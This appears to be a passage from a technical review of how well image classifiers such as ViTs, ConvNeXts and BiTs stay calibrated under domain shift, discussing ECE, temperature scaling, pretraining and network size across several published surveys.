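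The networks that were Pareto-optimal on clean ImageNet images, mostly the largest ViTs and Mixers, stayed Pareto-optimal on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. Calibration nevertheless got much worse in absolute terms, even for the better families. With a temperature fitted on clean images, ECE ranged from about 0.05 to 0.07 on ImageNetV2, from 0.05 to 0.20 on ImageNet-R and from 0.1 to 0.4 on ImageNet-A.

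Minderer and colleagues concluded that models that are well calibrated on ordinary images can reasonably be expected to stay well calibrated under unanticipated shifts. Earlier work on ImageNet-C, which compared methods of improving calibration instead of architectures, found the opposite. Both findings can be true, because a method may improve calibration on ordinary images only by changing average confidence, and the new average may be wrong for shifted images.

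Since ECE tends to rise with the error rate, the ViTs and Mixers may have stayed better calibrated simply because they stayed more accurate. Curves in the survey's appendix make it possible to check. For each family, Minderer and colleagues fitted the formula

$$\text{ECE} = a\,x^{k},$$

where $x$ is the classification error and $a$ and $k$ are constants for that family. They fitted one curve to the ImageNet-C results and another to the results on the remaining four sets, all after temperature scaling. For the ViTs on ImageNet-C, $a$ is 0.09 and $k$ is 0.98, so the curve gives an ECE of about 0.05 when half of the predictions are wrong. The table applies the same calculation to the other families.

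| Family | ECE at 50% error, ImageNet-C | ECE at 50% error, other four sets |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| ViT | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| MLP-Mixer | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| SimCLR | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| BiT | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| ResNeXt-WSL | 0.09 | 0.13 |

On corrupted images, the ViTs and Mixers have about half the ECE of the BiTs at the same error rate, so higher accuracy does not fully explain their better calibration. On the other four sets, the difference in ECE at the same error rate nearly disappears. The fits for those sets have wide confidence intervals, but they suggest that on natural shifts the ViTs and Mixers are better calibrated mainly because they make fewer mistakes.

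The SimCLR networks are ResNets, but at equal error on ImageNet-C they are as well calibrated as the transformers and much better calibrated than the BiTs, which are also ResNets. Their ECE on these images is higher because they are less accurate.

Minderer and colleagues also asked how much these differences in ECE matter to a user. They considered a system that can decline to answer at a fixed cost, for instance by passing the case to a doctor, and for which a wrong answer costs more. They compared pairs of networks in which one was more accurate and the other better calibrated. When the system declined up to about 70% of cases, the more accurate network nearly always had the lower total cost. This was generally true even for the ResNeXt-WSL network and the small ViT above, where one network's advantage in accuracy and the other's advantage in ECE were both 0.03. For this common use, the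 small differences in ECE between good networks matter less than their accuracy, though the result could differ for users whose errors have other costs.

### ConvNeXt and Swin

The 2021 survey did not include ConvNeXt, which Liu and colleagues published a year later. Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022) added it in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest* and disputed the growing consensus that transformers are more robust and better calibrated than convolutional networks.

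They objected to the comparisons behind that consensus. Some researchers had compared modern transformers with old or simple convolutional networks, or transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21K with convolutional networks trained only on ImageNet-1K. Others had matched networks by parameter count, which is a poor guide to what a network can do. For example, a ConvNeXt with 88 million parameters is far more accurate than a BiT with 936 million. One group had tried to equalise training by cutting a transformer's schedule from 300 passes through the data to 100 and dropping some of its usual augmentation, which made the transformer much less accurate than usual.

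Pinto and colleagues therefore kept the training procedure that each network's developers had designed. They tested six BiTs, three ConvNeXts, two ViTs and two Swin transformers. A Swin transformer computes self-attention inside small windows of the image and shifts the windows between layers so that information can pass from one window to the next. All 13 networks were pretrained on ImageNet-21K and then trained on ImageNet-1K. The table gives accuracy and ECE for five of them, without temperature scaling.

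| Network | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-XL | 86.6%, 0.024 | 77.2%, 0.040 | 66.0%, 0.029 | 61.1%, 0.075 | 52.7%, 0.112 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 85.5%, 0.029 | 75.4%, 0.029 | 62.5%, 0.026 | 52.6%, 0.083 | 48.6%, 0.089 |
| Swin-L | 85.8%, 0.055 | 76.7%, 0.030 | 64.2%, 0.021 | 59.5%, 0.062 | 48.9%, 0.087 |
| ViT-L/16 | 84.4%, 0.018 | 74.3%, 0.053 | 61.5%, 0.031 | 47.1%, 0.120 | 46.0%, 0.107 |
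| BiT-R152x4 | 78.2%, 0.094 | 67.1%, 0.158 | 47.6%, 0.153 | 30.8%, 0.299 | 35.1%, 0.315 |

On clean images, the most accurate convolutional network, ConvNeXt-XL, had less than half the ECE of the most accurate transformer, Swin-L. Pinto and colleagues present this as favouring convolutional networks, but the comparison depends on the choice of transformer. The two ViTs were less accurate than the ConvNeXts but had the lowest ECE of all 13 networks, at 0.014 and 0.018.

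No design had the lowest ECE on every shifted dataset. Swin-L had the lowest on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, ConvNeXt-B on ImageNetV2, and the smaller Swin on ImageNet-Sketch. The ConvNeXts and Swins had similar ECE on most sets, and both had much lower ECE than the BiTs. The transformers would have looked clearly better if the BiTs had been the only convolutional networks in the comparison.

These results also show exceptions to the earlier finding that Pareto-optimal networks stay Pareto-optimal under shift. ViT-L/16 is Pareto-optimal among the 13 networks on clean images, but ConvNeXt-B is both more accurate and better calibrated than it on all four shifted sets. Conversely, two ConvNeXts beat Swin-L on both measures on clean images, but Swin-L is Pareto-optimal on every shifted set. Its ECE fell from 0.055 on ImageNet to 0.021 on ImageNet-R, while its accuracy fell by more than 21 points.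 A network that starts out underconfident would behave like this, so Swin-L's good results may be due more to its low initial confidence than to any ability to recognise difficult images. Signed confidence gaps would show whether this is the case, but Pinto and colleagues report only the unsigned error.

Preparing the test images identically for every model put the BiTs at a disadvantage. In the main tests, Pinto and colleagues resized every image to 256 × 256 pixels and cropped out the central 224 × 224. When they instead used the settings that the software library recommends for each model, the accuracy of BiT-R101x1 on clean images rose from 75.9% to 82.0%, and its ECE fell from 0.051 to 0.012. It was then more accurate and better calibrated on these images than the smaller ViT, which had an accuracy of 77.9% and an ECE of 0.014 with its own recommended settings. The ViT still had a lower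 ECE on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. The results for the ConvNeXts, ViTs and Swins hardly changed.

Pinto and colleagues also tested whether self-attention keeps a network from relying on superficial features. They joined pictures of digits to small photographs of vehicles so that either half was enough to identify the class, and trained each network on the joined pictures. After training, accuracy stayed above 95% when they randomised the photographs but dropped to about 50%, the level of guessing, when they randomised the digits. The transformers had learned the simple digits and ignored the photographs, just as the convolutional networks had. This result weakens one popular explanation for why transformers should handle shifted images better, although the experiment did not measure calibration.

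### Confident errors on ImageNet-R

Even a perfectly calibrated classifier makes some confident errors, but Pinto and colleagues found a more serious problem on ImageNet-R, where networks with a low ECE were often more confident when they were wrong than when they were right.

The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) measures how well a system catches its errors by rejecting its least confident predictions first. The PRR is 1 if the system rejects all its errors before any correct prediction, 0 if it does no better than rejecting at random, and negative if it tends to reject correct predictions before errors. On clean images, all 13 networks scored between 0.67 and 0.76. On ImageNet-R, 12 of the 13 scored below zero. ViT-L/16 scored −0.34 with an expected calibration error (ECE) of only 0.031, and ConvNeXt-B scored −0.40 with an ECE of 0.026. If a hospital used such a network to choose which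 similarly unusual images doctors should review, it would tend to send them correctly classified images before misclassified ones, despite the small calibration error.

The two results can occur together. Suppose a network assigns a confidence of 0.63 to half of its predictions, and 60% of those are correct. It assigns 0.60 to the other half, and 63% of those are correct. Its ECE is 0.03, yet the more confident half contains more errors.

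The example works only because the two confidence values are close. In a well-calibrated classifier whose confidence varies widely, the more confident predictions must be correct more often. With a mean confidence near 0.6 and an ECE of 0.031, correct predictions can be less confident on average than wrong ones only if the standard deviation of the confidence is below about 0.14. That spread would be unusually narrow for a set that mixes easy paintings with difficult cartoons.

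The PRR results on this set were also unstable. Swin-L had the only positive score, 0.37, but this dropped to −0.25 with the recommended image preparation, while its accuracy and ECE hardly changed. The advice to test whether confidence separates correct predictions from errors is sound, because ECE does not measure this. The finding that modern networks tend to give errors higher confidence than correct predictions on ImageNet-R needs replication before anyone relies on it.

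### Training method in a survey of 523 classifiers

Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, tested far more networks, but on fewer kinds of images. They took 523 ImageNet classifiers from two public software libraries and measured ECE with 15 equal-width bins. Their calibration results are all for ordinary ImageNet images and don't directly show how calibration changes under domain shift.

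They also measured how well confidence ranks predictions, using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 50% corresponds to chance.

One group of ViTs did better than all other networks on both ECE and AUROC, including at equal size and after temperature scaling. The best calibrated was a very small ViT with an ECE of 0.0054. Another network in the group could reach 99% accuracy by classifying only the 47% of images on which it was most confident. EfficientNet-V2-XL, a convolutional network with high overall accuracy, could not reach 95% at any confidence threshold.

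Other ViTs lacked this advantage, although they shared the basic architecture. The successful ones came from a few training procedures, including the original one of Dosovitskiy and colleagues. Galil and colleagues could not find the cause. The amount of training data did not explain the difference, because some successful ViTs had no pretraining, while some unsuccessful ones had seen similar amounts of data. The settings and augmentations they compared showed no clear pattern either. Galil and colleagues leave open whether the cause lies in the architecture or the training.

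Another part of their study compares pairs of networks that differ in only one respect, which gives cleaner evidence on training. The largest improvement in both ECE and AUROC came from distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce a teacher network's outputs. Students often did better than other networks of the same design, even when the teacher was poorly calibrated. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K and adversarial training, which uses deliberately altered images, helped less.

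Galil and colleagues found almost no correlation between ECE and accuracy across all 523 classifiers. Within individual families the correlation was often strong, but it was positive in some and negative in others. So more accurate classifiers are not generally better calibrated on ordinary images. The relation that Minderer and colleagues observed on shifted images may still hold, because accuracy varies much more on those images and errors are common enough to dominate the ECE.

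### Is architecture a major determinant of calibration?

A survey of released models is useful for choosing among existing networks, since that choice depends on how the networks behave, whatever the reason. However, it cannot isolate the effect of architecture, because released networks also differ in their training data, augmentation, loss function, length of training and image resolution. Developers choose these settings to suit each design, so the settings vary with the architecture.

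Minderer and colleagues suggest that "architecture is a major determinant of calibration properties". In their experiments, neither model size nor the amount or length of pretraining could explain the differences in calibration between model families, which leaves architecture as the likely cause. They also speculate that ViTs and Mixers benefit from lacking convolutional networks' built-in preference for local patterns.

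The comparison of ViTs, Mixers and BiTs best supports this view. Overlapping groups of researchers developed all three and pretrained them on large labelled collections, so their training was more alike than that of most families in the survey. But it was not identical, and the argument by elimination works only if it covers every important alternative, whereas it omits, for example, the kind of labels used in pretraining. BiT and SimCLR are both ResNets, and some of their networks have almost the same number of parameters, so architecture cannot explain why their calibration differs clearly on clean images and even more on corrupted ones at equal error.

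In one of the survey's experiments, Minderer and colleagues trained copies of EfficientNet-B4, a convolutional network, with different amounts of label smoothing and tested them on ImageNet-C. Before temperature scaling, a copy trained with smoothing always had the lowest ECE, and the best amount of smoothing depended on the severity of the corruption. After temperature scaling, the copy trained without smoothing was the best calibrated at every severity. Two released networks with the same architecture could therefore rank in either order on calibration, depending on how they were trained and whether the comparison used temperature scaling.

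But temperature scaling doesn't remove every effect of training. In the survey by Galil and colleagues, the differences among the ViTs persisted after temperature scaling. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that architecture largely determines calibration, unless the less successful ViTs had architectural changes that matter more than they appear to.

Pinto and colleagues provide another test because they also measured ConvNeXt-B, ConvNeXt-L and Swin-B without pretraining on ImageNet-21K. The table gives the ECE of the two smaller networks, ConvNeXt-B and Swin-B, with and without this pretraining, using the recommended image preparation.

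| Network | Pretraining on ImageNet-21K | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | Yes | 0.029 | 0.026 | 0.089 |
| ConvNeXt-B | No | 0.033 | 0.082 | 0.228 |
| Swin-B | Yes | 0.085 | 0.021 | 0.075 |
| Swin-B | No | 0.051 | 0.087 | 0.228 |

On ImageNet-Sketch drawings, omitting pretraining raised ECE by about 0.14 for the ConvNeXt and 0.15 for the Swin. Switching between the two architectures with the same pretraining changed ECE by less than 0.02. Omitting pretraining also lowered accuracy on these drawings by 10 to 13 points, which accounts for much of the rise in ECE. On clean images, architecture affected ECE more than pretraining did. This partly explains why Minderer and colleagues, who measured ECE on clean images after temperature scaling, found that the amount of pretraining had little effect.

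The ConvNeXt results count against the narrower idea that avoiding convolutions improves calibration, since a fully convolutional network did about as well as the best transformers. Architecture could still matter in other ways. ConvNeXt uses several components taken from transformers, such as their activation function and type of normalisation, and Pinto and colleagues suggest that these may explain its good calibration. But ConvNeXt also uses the transformers' training methods, so its results can't separate the effect of the components from the effect of training. The surveys establish that released families differ in calibration and that training alone can produce differences as large as those between architectures, but not how much of the difference between a ViT and a BiT comes from the design.

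Training every architecture the same way would not fully solve the problem, because a single procedure may suit one design better than another, as happened to the transformer with the shortened schedule. A stronger test would train each architecture under several procedures, including the one preferred for it, and check whether the ranking stays the same.

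## Surveys of newer models, which start out underconfident

Unlike Pinto and colleagues, Hekler and colleagues looked at the direction of the calibration error as well as its size. They found that three newer networks were underconfident on ordinary ImageNet images and became better calibrated as the images got worse.

### Six networks on ImageNet

The survey covers one trained network from each of six families, all taken from the public software library timm.

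| Network | Design | Training before ImageNet-1K | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | None | Older |
| Swin-S3-B | Transformer with local windows | None | Older |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | ImageNet-21K | Older |
| ConvNeXt-B | Convolutional | ImageNet-21K | Newer |
| BEiT-B/16 | Transformer | ImageNet-21K, first by masked image modelling, then with labels | Newer |
| EVA-S/14 | Transformer | ImageNet-21K, by masked image modelling | Newer |

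Masked image modelling trains a network to predict hidden parts of each picture, so it needs no labels. Hekler and colleagues call the newer networks foundation models, meaning networks trained on broad data and then used for many tasks. The amount of pretraining data does not distinguish the two groups, because the ViT was also pretrained on ImageNet-21K.

On clean images, ConvNeXt had 86.2% accuracy and an ECE of 0.094, while the ViT had 81.8% and 0.038. Across the six networks, ECE tended to be higher where accuracy was higher. In 2021, by contrast, Minderer and colleagues had found that some of the most accurate families were among the best calibrated. The newer networks' calibration errors were mostly due to underconfidence. Binning cannot have produced a difference in ECE this large. Hekler and colleagues tested on 45,000 images in 15 bins, and at an accuracy of 0.86, a bin of 3,000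 images would differ from its true accuracy by only about 0.005. The pattern also held with 25 and 50 bins, and when they measured the largest error in any bin or the root mean square error instead of the average.

As the corruptions in ImageNet-C became more severe, accuracy fell for every network, while ECE rose for the older networks and fell for the newer ones. On ImageNetV2, ECE was 0.016 to 0.051 higher than on clean images for the older networks and 0.022 to 0.037 lower for the newer ones.

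### Cancellation, or a smaller rise in the confidence gap

Two things could explain why the newer networks are better calibrated on shifted images. The shift may offset part of their initial underconfidence, as described earlier. Or their confidence gap may rise less, because they lose less accuracy or because their confidence follows accuracy more closely. Only a smaller rise would be useful at every strength of shift.

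Hekler and colleagues favour cancellation, and their reliability diagrams support it. A reliability diagram plots the accuracy in each bin against the confidence, so a perfectly calibrated network lies on the diagonal and an underconfident one lies above it. The newer networks lie above the diagonal on clean images, as cancellation requires. The diagrams are less direct evidence of the size of the rise, because each covers only one set of images. To measure the rise, we have to subtract a network's position on clean images from its position on shifted ones.

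The ImageNetV2 results allow a rough version of that subtraction. If the newer networks are underconfident in every bin on both sets of images, and the older ones are overconfident in every bin on both, each change in ECE is the same size as the change in the gap, meaning confidence minus accuracy. Under that assumption, the gap rises by 0.022 to 0.037 for the newer networks and by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older ones. These ranges overlap, so the newer networks' advantage on this mild shift could come largely from starting out underconfident. If an older network was slightly underconfident on clean images and became overconfident under the shift, its gap rose by more than its ECE did, and the two groups differ more than calculated here.

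Recalibration helps to separate the explanations because it removes the initial underconfidence. Hekler and colleagues fitted several methods on 5,000 clean images and excluded the corrupted copies of those images from the tests. Temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's ECE on clean images from 0.094 to 0.016. In an underconfident network, it also raises confidence on shifted images, which worsens calibration once the shift has already removed the underconfidence. Temperature scaling raised EVA's ECE by 0.018 at severity 4 of ImageNet-C and by 0.034 at severity 5. On the natural shifts, recalibration considerably improved ConvNeXt's calibration on ImageNetV2 but worsened it on ImageNet-A, and it worsened EVA's calibration on both.

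Cancellation predicts these reversals, but it does not explain why the newer networks had a lower ECE than the older ones even after recalibration and under severe shift. Recalibration had removed most of the newer networks' initial underconfidence, so their confidence gap must also have risen less than that of the older ones. This is probably partly because they lost less accuracy.

Figures from the survey by Pinto and colleagues suggest that ConvNeXt's confidence also follows its accuracy more closely than some older networks' confidence does. Between ImageNet and ImageNet-Sketch, their ConvNeXt-B lost 36.9 points of accuracy, and its ECE rose from 0.029 to 0.089. The gap between mean confidence and accuracy cannot exceed the ECE in either direction, so confidence minus accuracy rose by at most 11.8 points. Mean confidence therefore fell by at least 25 points, or 68% of the lost accuracy.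 BiT-R152x4 lost 43.1 points of accuracy, and its ECE rose from 0.094 to 0.315. If it was overconfident in every bin on ImageNet-Sketch, as is likely at 35% accuracy, its mean confidence fell by at most 21 points, or 49% of the lost accuracy. The survey prepared images the same way for every model, which hurt BiT's results, so the true difference may be smaller.

### When recalibration carries over to shifted images

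The other networks in Hekler and colleagues' survey responded differently to recalibration. ResNet-50 and the ViT improved on both natural shifts, more on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet-A. Swin hardly changed on any images, and Hekler and colleagues suggest that something in its design may hinder recalibration. For temperature scaling, a simpler explanation is that the best temperature on clean images was close to 1, so applying it would change almost nothing on the shifted images either.

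Isotonic regression, which maps old probabilities to new ones with a curve that never decreases, and spline calibration, which fits a smooth curve, are more flexible than temperature scaling. They did better than temperature scaling on clean ImageNet images, but the difference shrank as the shift grew, and at severity 5 temperature scaling was better for the ViT. A detailed curve fitted to clean images presumably captures features of those images that the corruption destroys.

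Whether recalibration helps under shift should depend on whether the network starts out overconfident or underconfident. Correcting overconfidence lowers the network's confidence, which harder images also require. Consistent with this, *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) reports that after temperature scaling on ImageNet, CLIP networks that had not trained on ImageNet's labels were better calibrated than the others on clean images, and that the benefit carried over to shifted sets, including ImageNet-A. Part of the comparison uses NLL, which depends on accuracy as well as calibration. *Breast Ultrasound AI Under Dataset Shift* likewise found that temperature scaling improved ECE more on external images than on internal ones, the opposite of EVA's result.

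Hekler and colleagues recommend ConvNeXt because temperature scaling corrects its calibration error on clean images and because it stays reliable under shift. But on ImageNet-A, their ConvNeXt was better calibrated without temperature scaling. A user with one fixed temperature must therefore choose between good calibration on ordinary images and under severe shift.

### Other ConvNeXts are much less underconfident

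Hekler and colleagues tested one network per family, so their results cannot separate the properties of a family from those of the particular trained weights. *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (Vishniakov, Shen and Liu, 2023) provides a check by testing other networks. It covers a ConvNeXt-B and a ViT-B/16, both pretrained on ImageNet-21K and both with an accuracy of 85.5%, and two CLIP networks of similar size. The ViT is a DeiT3, which keeps the standard ViT architecture but uses an improved training procedure. An appendix covers other sizes. The table gives ECE with 15 bins and no recalibration, on ImageNet and then ImageNet-R.

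| Network | Tiny | Small | Base | Large | Huge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt, supervised | 0.021, 0.073 | 0.022, 0.035 | 0.025, 0.028 | 0.029, 0.022 | 0.031, 0.023 |
| ViT, supervised | – | 0.034, 0.056 | 0.043, 0.041 | 0.047, 0.037 | 0.041, 0.037 |
| ConvNeXt, CLIP | – | – | 0.085, 0.141 | 0.017, 0.080 | 0.019, 0.090 |
| ViT, CLIP | – | – | 0.073, 0.133 | 0.030, 0.094 | 0.031, 0.098 |

Vishniakov and colleagues describe the supervised networks as slightly underconfident, the same direction of error that Hekler and colleagues found. For the larger networks, ECE was lower on ImageNet-R than on clean images. ConvNeXt's ECE fell from 0.031 to 0.023 in the Huge version but rose from 0.021 to 0.073 in the Tiny one. A survey that included only the Tiny version would therefore have grouped ConvNeXt with the older designs.

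The studies disagree about how underconfident these models are. Vishniakov and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.025 for ConvNeXt-B on clean images. This is close to the 0.029 that Pinto and colleagues found, but about a quarter of the 0.094 in Hekler and colleagues' survey. Differences in binning cannot explain this gap. An ECE of 0.025 means that mean confidence was within 2.5 points of accuracy, so it was between 83% and 88%. If the ConvNeXt in Hekler and colleagues' survey was underconfident in every bin, its mean confidence was about 77%, at least six points lower.

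The networks or the test images must therefore have differed. The accuracies, 86.2% and 85.5%, are also too far apart to be explained by testing on a random 90% of the same validation images, which would typically shift accuracy by about 0.05 points. The two groups may have used different versions of the trained weights or prepared the images differently. Either way, ConvNeXt-B with this pretraining is not always strongly underconfident. When it isn't, there is much less initial calibration error for a shift to cancel.

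Vishniakov and colleagues also question whether architecture is the main influence on calibration. Their base-sized CLIP networks were overconfident on both sets of images, while supervised networks with the same architectures were much better calibrated. On clean images, the supervised ConvNeXt-B had an ECE of 0.025, compared with 0.085 for the CLIP version and only 0.043 for the supervised ViT. However, the CLIP and supervised networks differed in both training data and objective, and the CLIP networks had never trained on ImageNet's labels. The larger CLIP networks had a far lower ECE on clean images, but they also learned from two billion image–text pairs instead of 400 million, so the improvement could come from size, data or both.

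### Biomedical images

Hekler and colleagues also took ResNet, ViT, ConvNeXt and BEiT networks with ImageNet weights and adapted them to four medical tasks.

| Images | Number in the collection | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Breast ultrasound | 780 | Benign or malignant lesion |
| Skin lesions under a dermatoscope | 10,015 | Seven types of lesion |
| Retinal scans | 109,309 | Four classes of retinal condition |
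| Children's chest X-rays | More than 5,500 | Pneumonia or not |

For each task, Hekler and colleagues replaced the network's last layer, trained only that layer for several passes through the data, and then fine-tuned the whole network, changing the early layers less. The convolutional networks, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were both more accurate and better calibrated than the two transformers on all four tasks. The researchers attribute this to the convolutional networks' bias towards local patterns and textures, which suits images that are taken with a standard procedure and differ only in subtle signs of disease. ResNet's result is the more informative one. If it kept the pretraining listed above, it had seen less data than the ViT or BEiT, so the amount of pretraining doesn't explain its advantage. The fine-tuning procedure might explain it, if that procedure suited convolutional networks better.

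Convolutional models are not always well calibrated on medical images. In a glaucoma study, *Sparse-Observation Multi-Horizon Glaucoma Progression Forecasting with Biologically Constrained Temporal Consistency*, ConvNeXt had an ECE of 0.050 and a ViT had 0.073, but two small convolutional models, MobileNet and EfficientNet, had much higher ECEs of 0.153 and 0.304.

The breast ultrasound result is weak evidence in any case. If a fifth of the 780 images form the test set, each of 15 bins holds about ten images, and a perfectly calibrated network with 85% accuracy would still show an ECE of roughly 0.09. *Independent evaluation of machine learning and deep learning models* tested five other networks on this collection and on two larger sets of tissue images. It measured the highest ECE on the ultrasound images for every network and attributed unstable estimates partly to the small number of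 images per bin.

Recalibration helped about as much on skin lesions as it had on ImageNet, but less on the other three tasks. Temperature scaling and a close variant that blends in the original and uniform probabilities were the most reliable methods, whereas isotonic regression and splines had been better on ImageNet. The small number of held-out breast ultrasound images could explain why flexible methods did poorly on that task. This explanation is less convincing for the retinal scans, which are far more numerous.

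Domain shift was tested only on the skin lesion images, using 15 artificial corruptions at five severities. Some imitate flaws of real dermatoscope pictures, such as black corners or characters printed on the image. Under these corruptions, ECE rose with classification error for every architecture, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. BEiT lost the least accuracy and its ECE rose the least, but ConvNeXt remained the most accurate and had the lowest ECE.

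### Does training explain the robustness on ImageNet?

Hekler and colleagues infer from the skin lesion test that the newer networks' robustness on ImageNet comes from their training, above all from extensive pretraining on similar images, and not from their architecture. Their evidence is that ConvNeXt and BEiT lost the unusual behaviour after fine-tuning, even though their architecture had not changed.

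This shows that neither architecture is enough on its own to make ECE fall under shift. It is weaker evidence about what is enough, because fine-tuning changed the training procedure, the kind of image and the number of classes together, and the test also used different corruptions. The networks were still pretrained, since they started from their ImageNet weights, but the pretraining was no longer similar to the task. The ViT makes the cause harder to identify, since it was pretrained on ImageNet-21K and yet its ECE rose under shift, as it did for the older networks.

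A narrower version of the inference is more plausible. ECE falls under shift when a network starts out underconfident, so the skin lesion networks may have behaved normally simply because fine-tuning removed their underconfidence. The underconfidence itself would then need explaining, and the last stages of training are an obvious place to look. Hekler and colleagues list data augmentation, regularisation, architecture and pretraining as possible causes, and say that separating them would take large-scale training experiments.

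Other studies show how strongly such details affect confidence. CutMix augments training data by pasting part of one image onto another and mixing their labels in proportion to area. *OA-CutMix* (2026) changed the mixing so that the labels describe the combined image's contents more accurately. With the architectures unchanged, mean ECE over several datasets fell from 0.091 to 0.043 for ResNets and from 0.088 to 0.033 for DeiTs, which are ViTs with their own training procedure. The change in labels affected ECE far more than the difference between the two architectures did.

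Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, come closer to reproducing the whole pattern. They trained 420 networks on eight tasks with natural shifts, such as new hospital scanners and wildlife cameras in new places. Some networks were trained with both label smoothing and entropy regularisation, an extra loss term that rewards less certain predictions. Without recalibration, this combination gave the best calibration under shift. Methods that improved calibration under shift often worsened it on ordinary images. Changing the loss function can therefore produce the same trade-off that Hekler and colleagues observed in the newer networks.

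Roschewitz and colleagues also compared networks trained from scratch with networks fine-tuned from large pretrained models, including CLIP and DINOv2, which learned from images without labels. The fine-tuned networks were better calibrated on both ordinary and shifted images, whichever calibration method was used. This supports the idea that pretraining improves calibration under shift, but contradicts the idea that pretrained networks must be poorly calibrated on ordinary images to gain that benefit. The networks trained from scratch included a ViT and a small ConvNeXt, so the comparison is not simply between new and old architectures.

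In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) used satellite and aerial images to test pretrained networks that did not start out underconfident. They froze 16 networks and trained only a new linear classifier on the outputs of each. Eight had been pretrained on satellite or aerial images and seven on ordinary photographs. One of the seven was a large ConvNeXt trained with DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. On two datasets where all networks received the same colour channels, mean ECE on clean images was 0.023 for the satellite and aerial group and 0.024 for the photograph group. Under the heaviest artificial cloud, these rose to 0.44 and 0.25 respectively.

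Every network's calibration worsened as the corruptions intensified, even with temperature scaling. A more elaborate classifier roughly halved ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images. These networks did not start out with a large underconfidence that the clouds could offset. Those pretrained on satellite and aerial images became more overconfident than the others, which is evidence against the idea that similar pretraining data is enough to preserve calibration. Lehmann and colleagues found that these networks' internal representations changed less under corruption but lost just as much of the information needed for the task. A classifier's confidence is unlikely to fall much when its input barely changes.

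## Controlled experiments on network size and pretraining

Experiments within a single family of networks can vary size while keeping the design and most of the training fixed. In these experiments, larger networks are often worse calibrated on clean images, but the difference is large mainly when the training set is small. Under strong domain shift, larger networks are usually better calibrated, mostly because they make fewer errors.

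### Depth and width on CIFAR-100

The claim that larger networks are worse calibrated goes back to Guo and colleagues, who trained ResNets of different sizes on 45,000 images from CIFAR-100, a set of 60,000 photographs (32 × 32 pixels) in 100 classes. They varied depth while keeping 64 filters in every layer, and separately varied the number of filters per layer while keeping 14 layers. Classification error fell as the networks grew deeper or wider, but ECE rose substantially. Even the smallest networks were somewhat miscalibrated.

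The same researchers also compared a 110-layer ResNet with LeNet-5, a five-layer convolutional network from 1998. The table also includes their 152-layer ResNet on ImageNet. The last column is the ECE before temperature scaling divided by the error rate.

| Network | Images | Error | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling | ECE ÷ error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | CIFAR-10 | 15.6% | 0.030 | 0.009 | 0.19 |
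| ResNet-110 | CIFAR-10 | 6.2% | 0.046 | 0.008 | 0.74 |
| LeNet-5 | CIFAR-100 | 44.9% | 0.049 | 0.020 | 0.11 |
| ResNet-110 | CIFAR-100 | 27.8% | 0.165 | 0.013 | 0.59 |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 22.3% | 0.055 | 0.019 | 0.25 |

On CIFAR-100, the ResNet's error rate was 17 points lower than LeNet-5's, but its ECE was more than three times as high. The two networks differ in much besides size, so the depth and width series are better evidence about the effect of size. After temperature scaling, the ResNet was slightly better calibrated than LeNet-5 on CIFAR-100, and the two were about equal on CIFAR-10. Nearly all of the ResNet's extra calibration error was therefore excess average confidence, which temperature scaling can correct with a single parameter.

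### Why a larger network might become overconfident

Guo and colleagues attribute the trend to the training loss. Once a network classifies almost every training image correctly, it can still lower its training NLL by becoming more confident. Raising its confidence in a correct answer from 0.90 to 0.99, for example, reduces the loss on that image from 0.105 to 0.010 without changing the prediction. A larger network can reach a lower training NLL, so it becomes more confident on average. This confidence is too high on test images because the network still makes mistakes on them.

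They observed part of this process in a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. After a scheduled cut in the learning rate, test error kept falling, from 29% to 27%, while test NLL rose, so the network's probabilities were getting worse even as it got better at choosing the class. A developer who keeps the most accurate version will therefore tend to keep an overconfident one.

According to this explanation, size matters because it lets a network fit a limited set of images almost perfectly. The ratios of ECE to error rate in the last column of the table are consistent with this. If a network is overconfident in every bin, its ECE cannot exceed its error rate, so the ratio shows how close the network is to being certain of every prediction. ResNet-110 reached 59% of this limit on CIFAR-100 and 74% on CIFAR-10, each with 45,000 training images. ResNet-152 is deeper but reached only 25% on ImageNet,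 with 1.3 million training images. The datasets differ in other ways too, but in the experiments by Carrell and colleagues described earlier, overconfidence mostly disappeared when networks trained on fresh images throughout, which also supports the explanation.

Guo and colleagues also found influences on calibration other than size. They trained a 110-layer ResNet with stochastic depth, a method that randomly skips blocks during training. Its ECE on CIFAR-100 was 0.127, compared with 0.165 for the ordinary version, and its error was three percentage points lower. They also varied weight decay, a penalty on large weights, in a ResNet of the same depth. Calibration kept improving as they increased weight decay well beyond the setting that gave the best accuracy. Batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network during training, made a six-layer convolutional network slightly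 more accurate but worse calibrated.

In these results, network size alone does not explain overconfidence. Networks of the same size can differ considerably in calibration, and a large network may need stronger regularisation than a small one. Guo and colleagues link miscalibration to high capacity combined with weak regularisation, but say they cannot claim causality. They did not test shifted images.

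### Thousands of small architectures

*A Benchmark Study on Calibration* (Tao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) checked the claim on a much larger collection, NATS-Bench. This is a two-part public set of trained convolutional networks, built to study automatic architecture design.

- In the first part, the networks differ in the operations inside a repeated building block. The block has six connections, and each can be a 1 × 1 convolution, a 3 × 3 convolution, average pooling, a direct copy of the input or no connection at all. This gives 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, of which 6,466 are really different.
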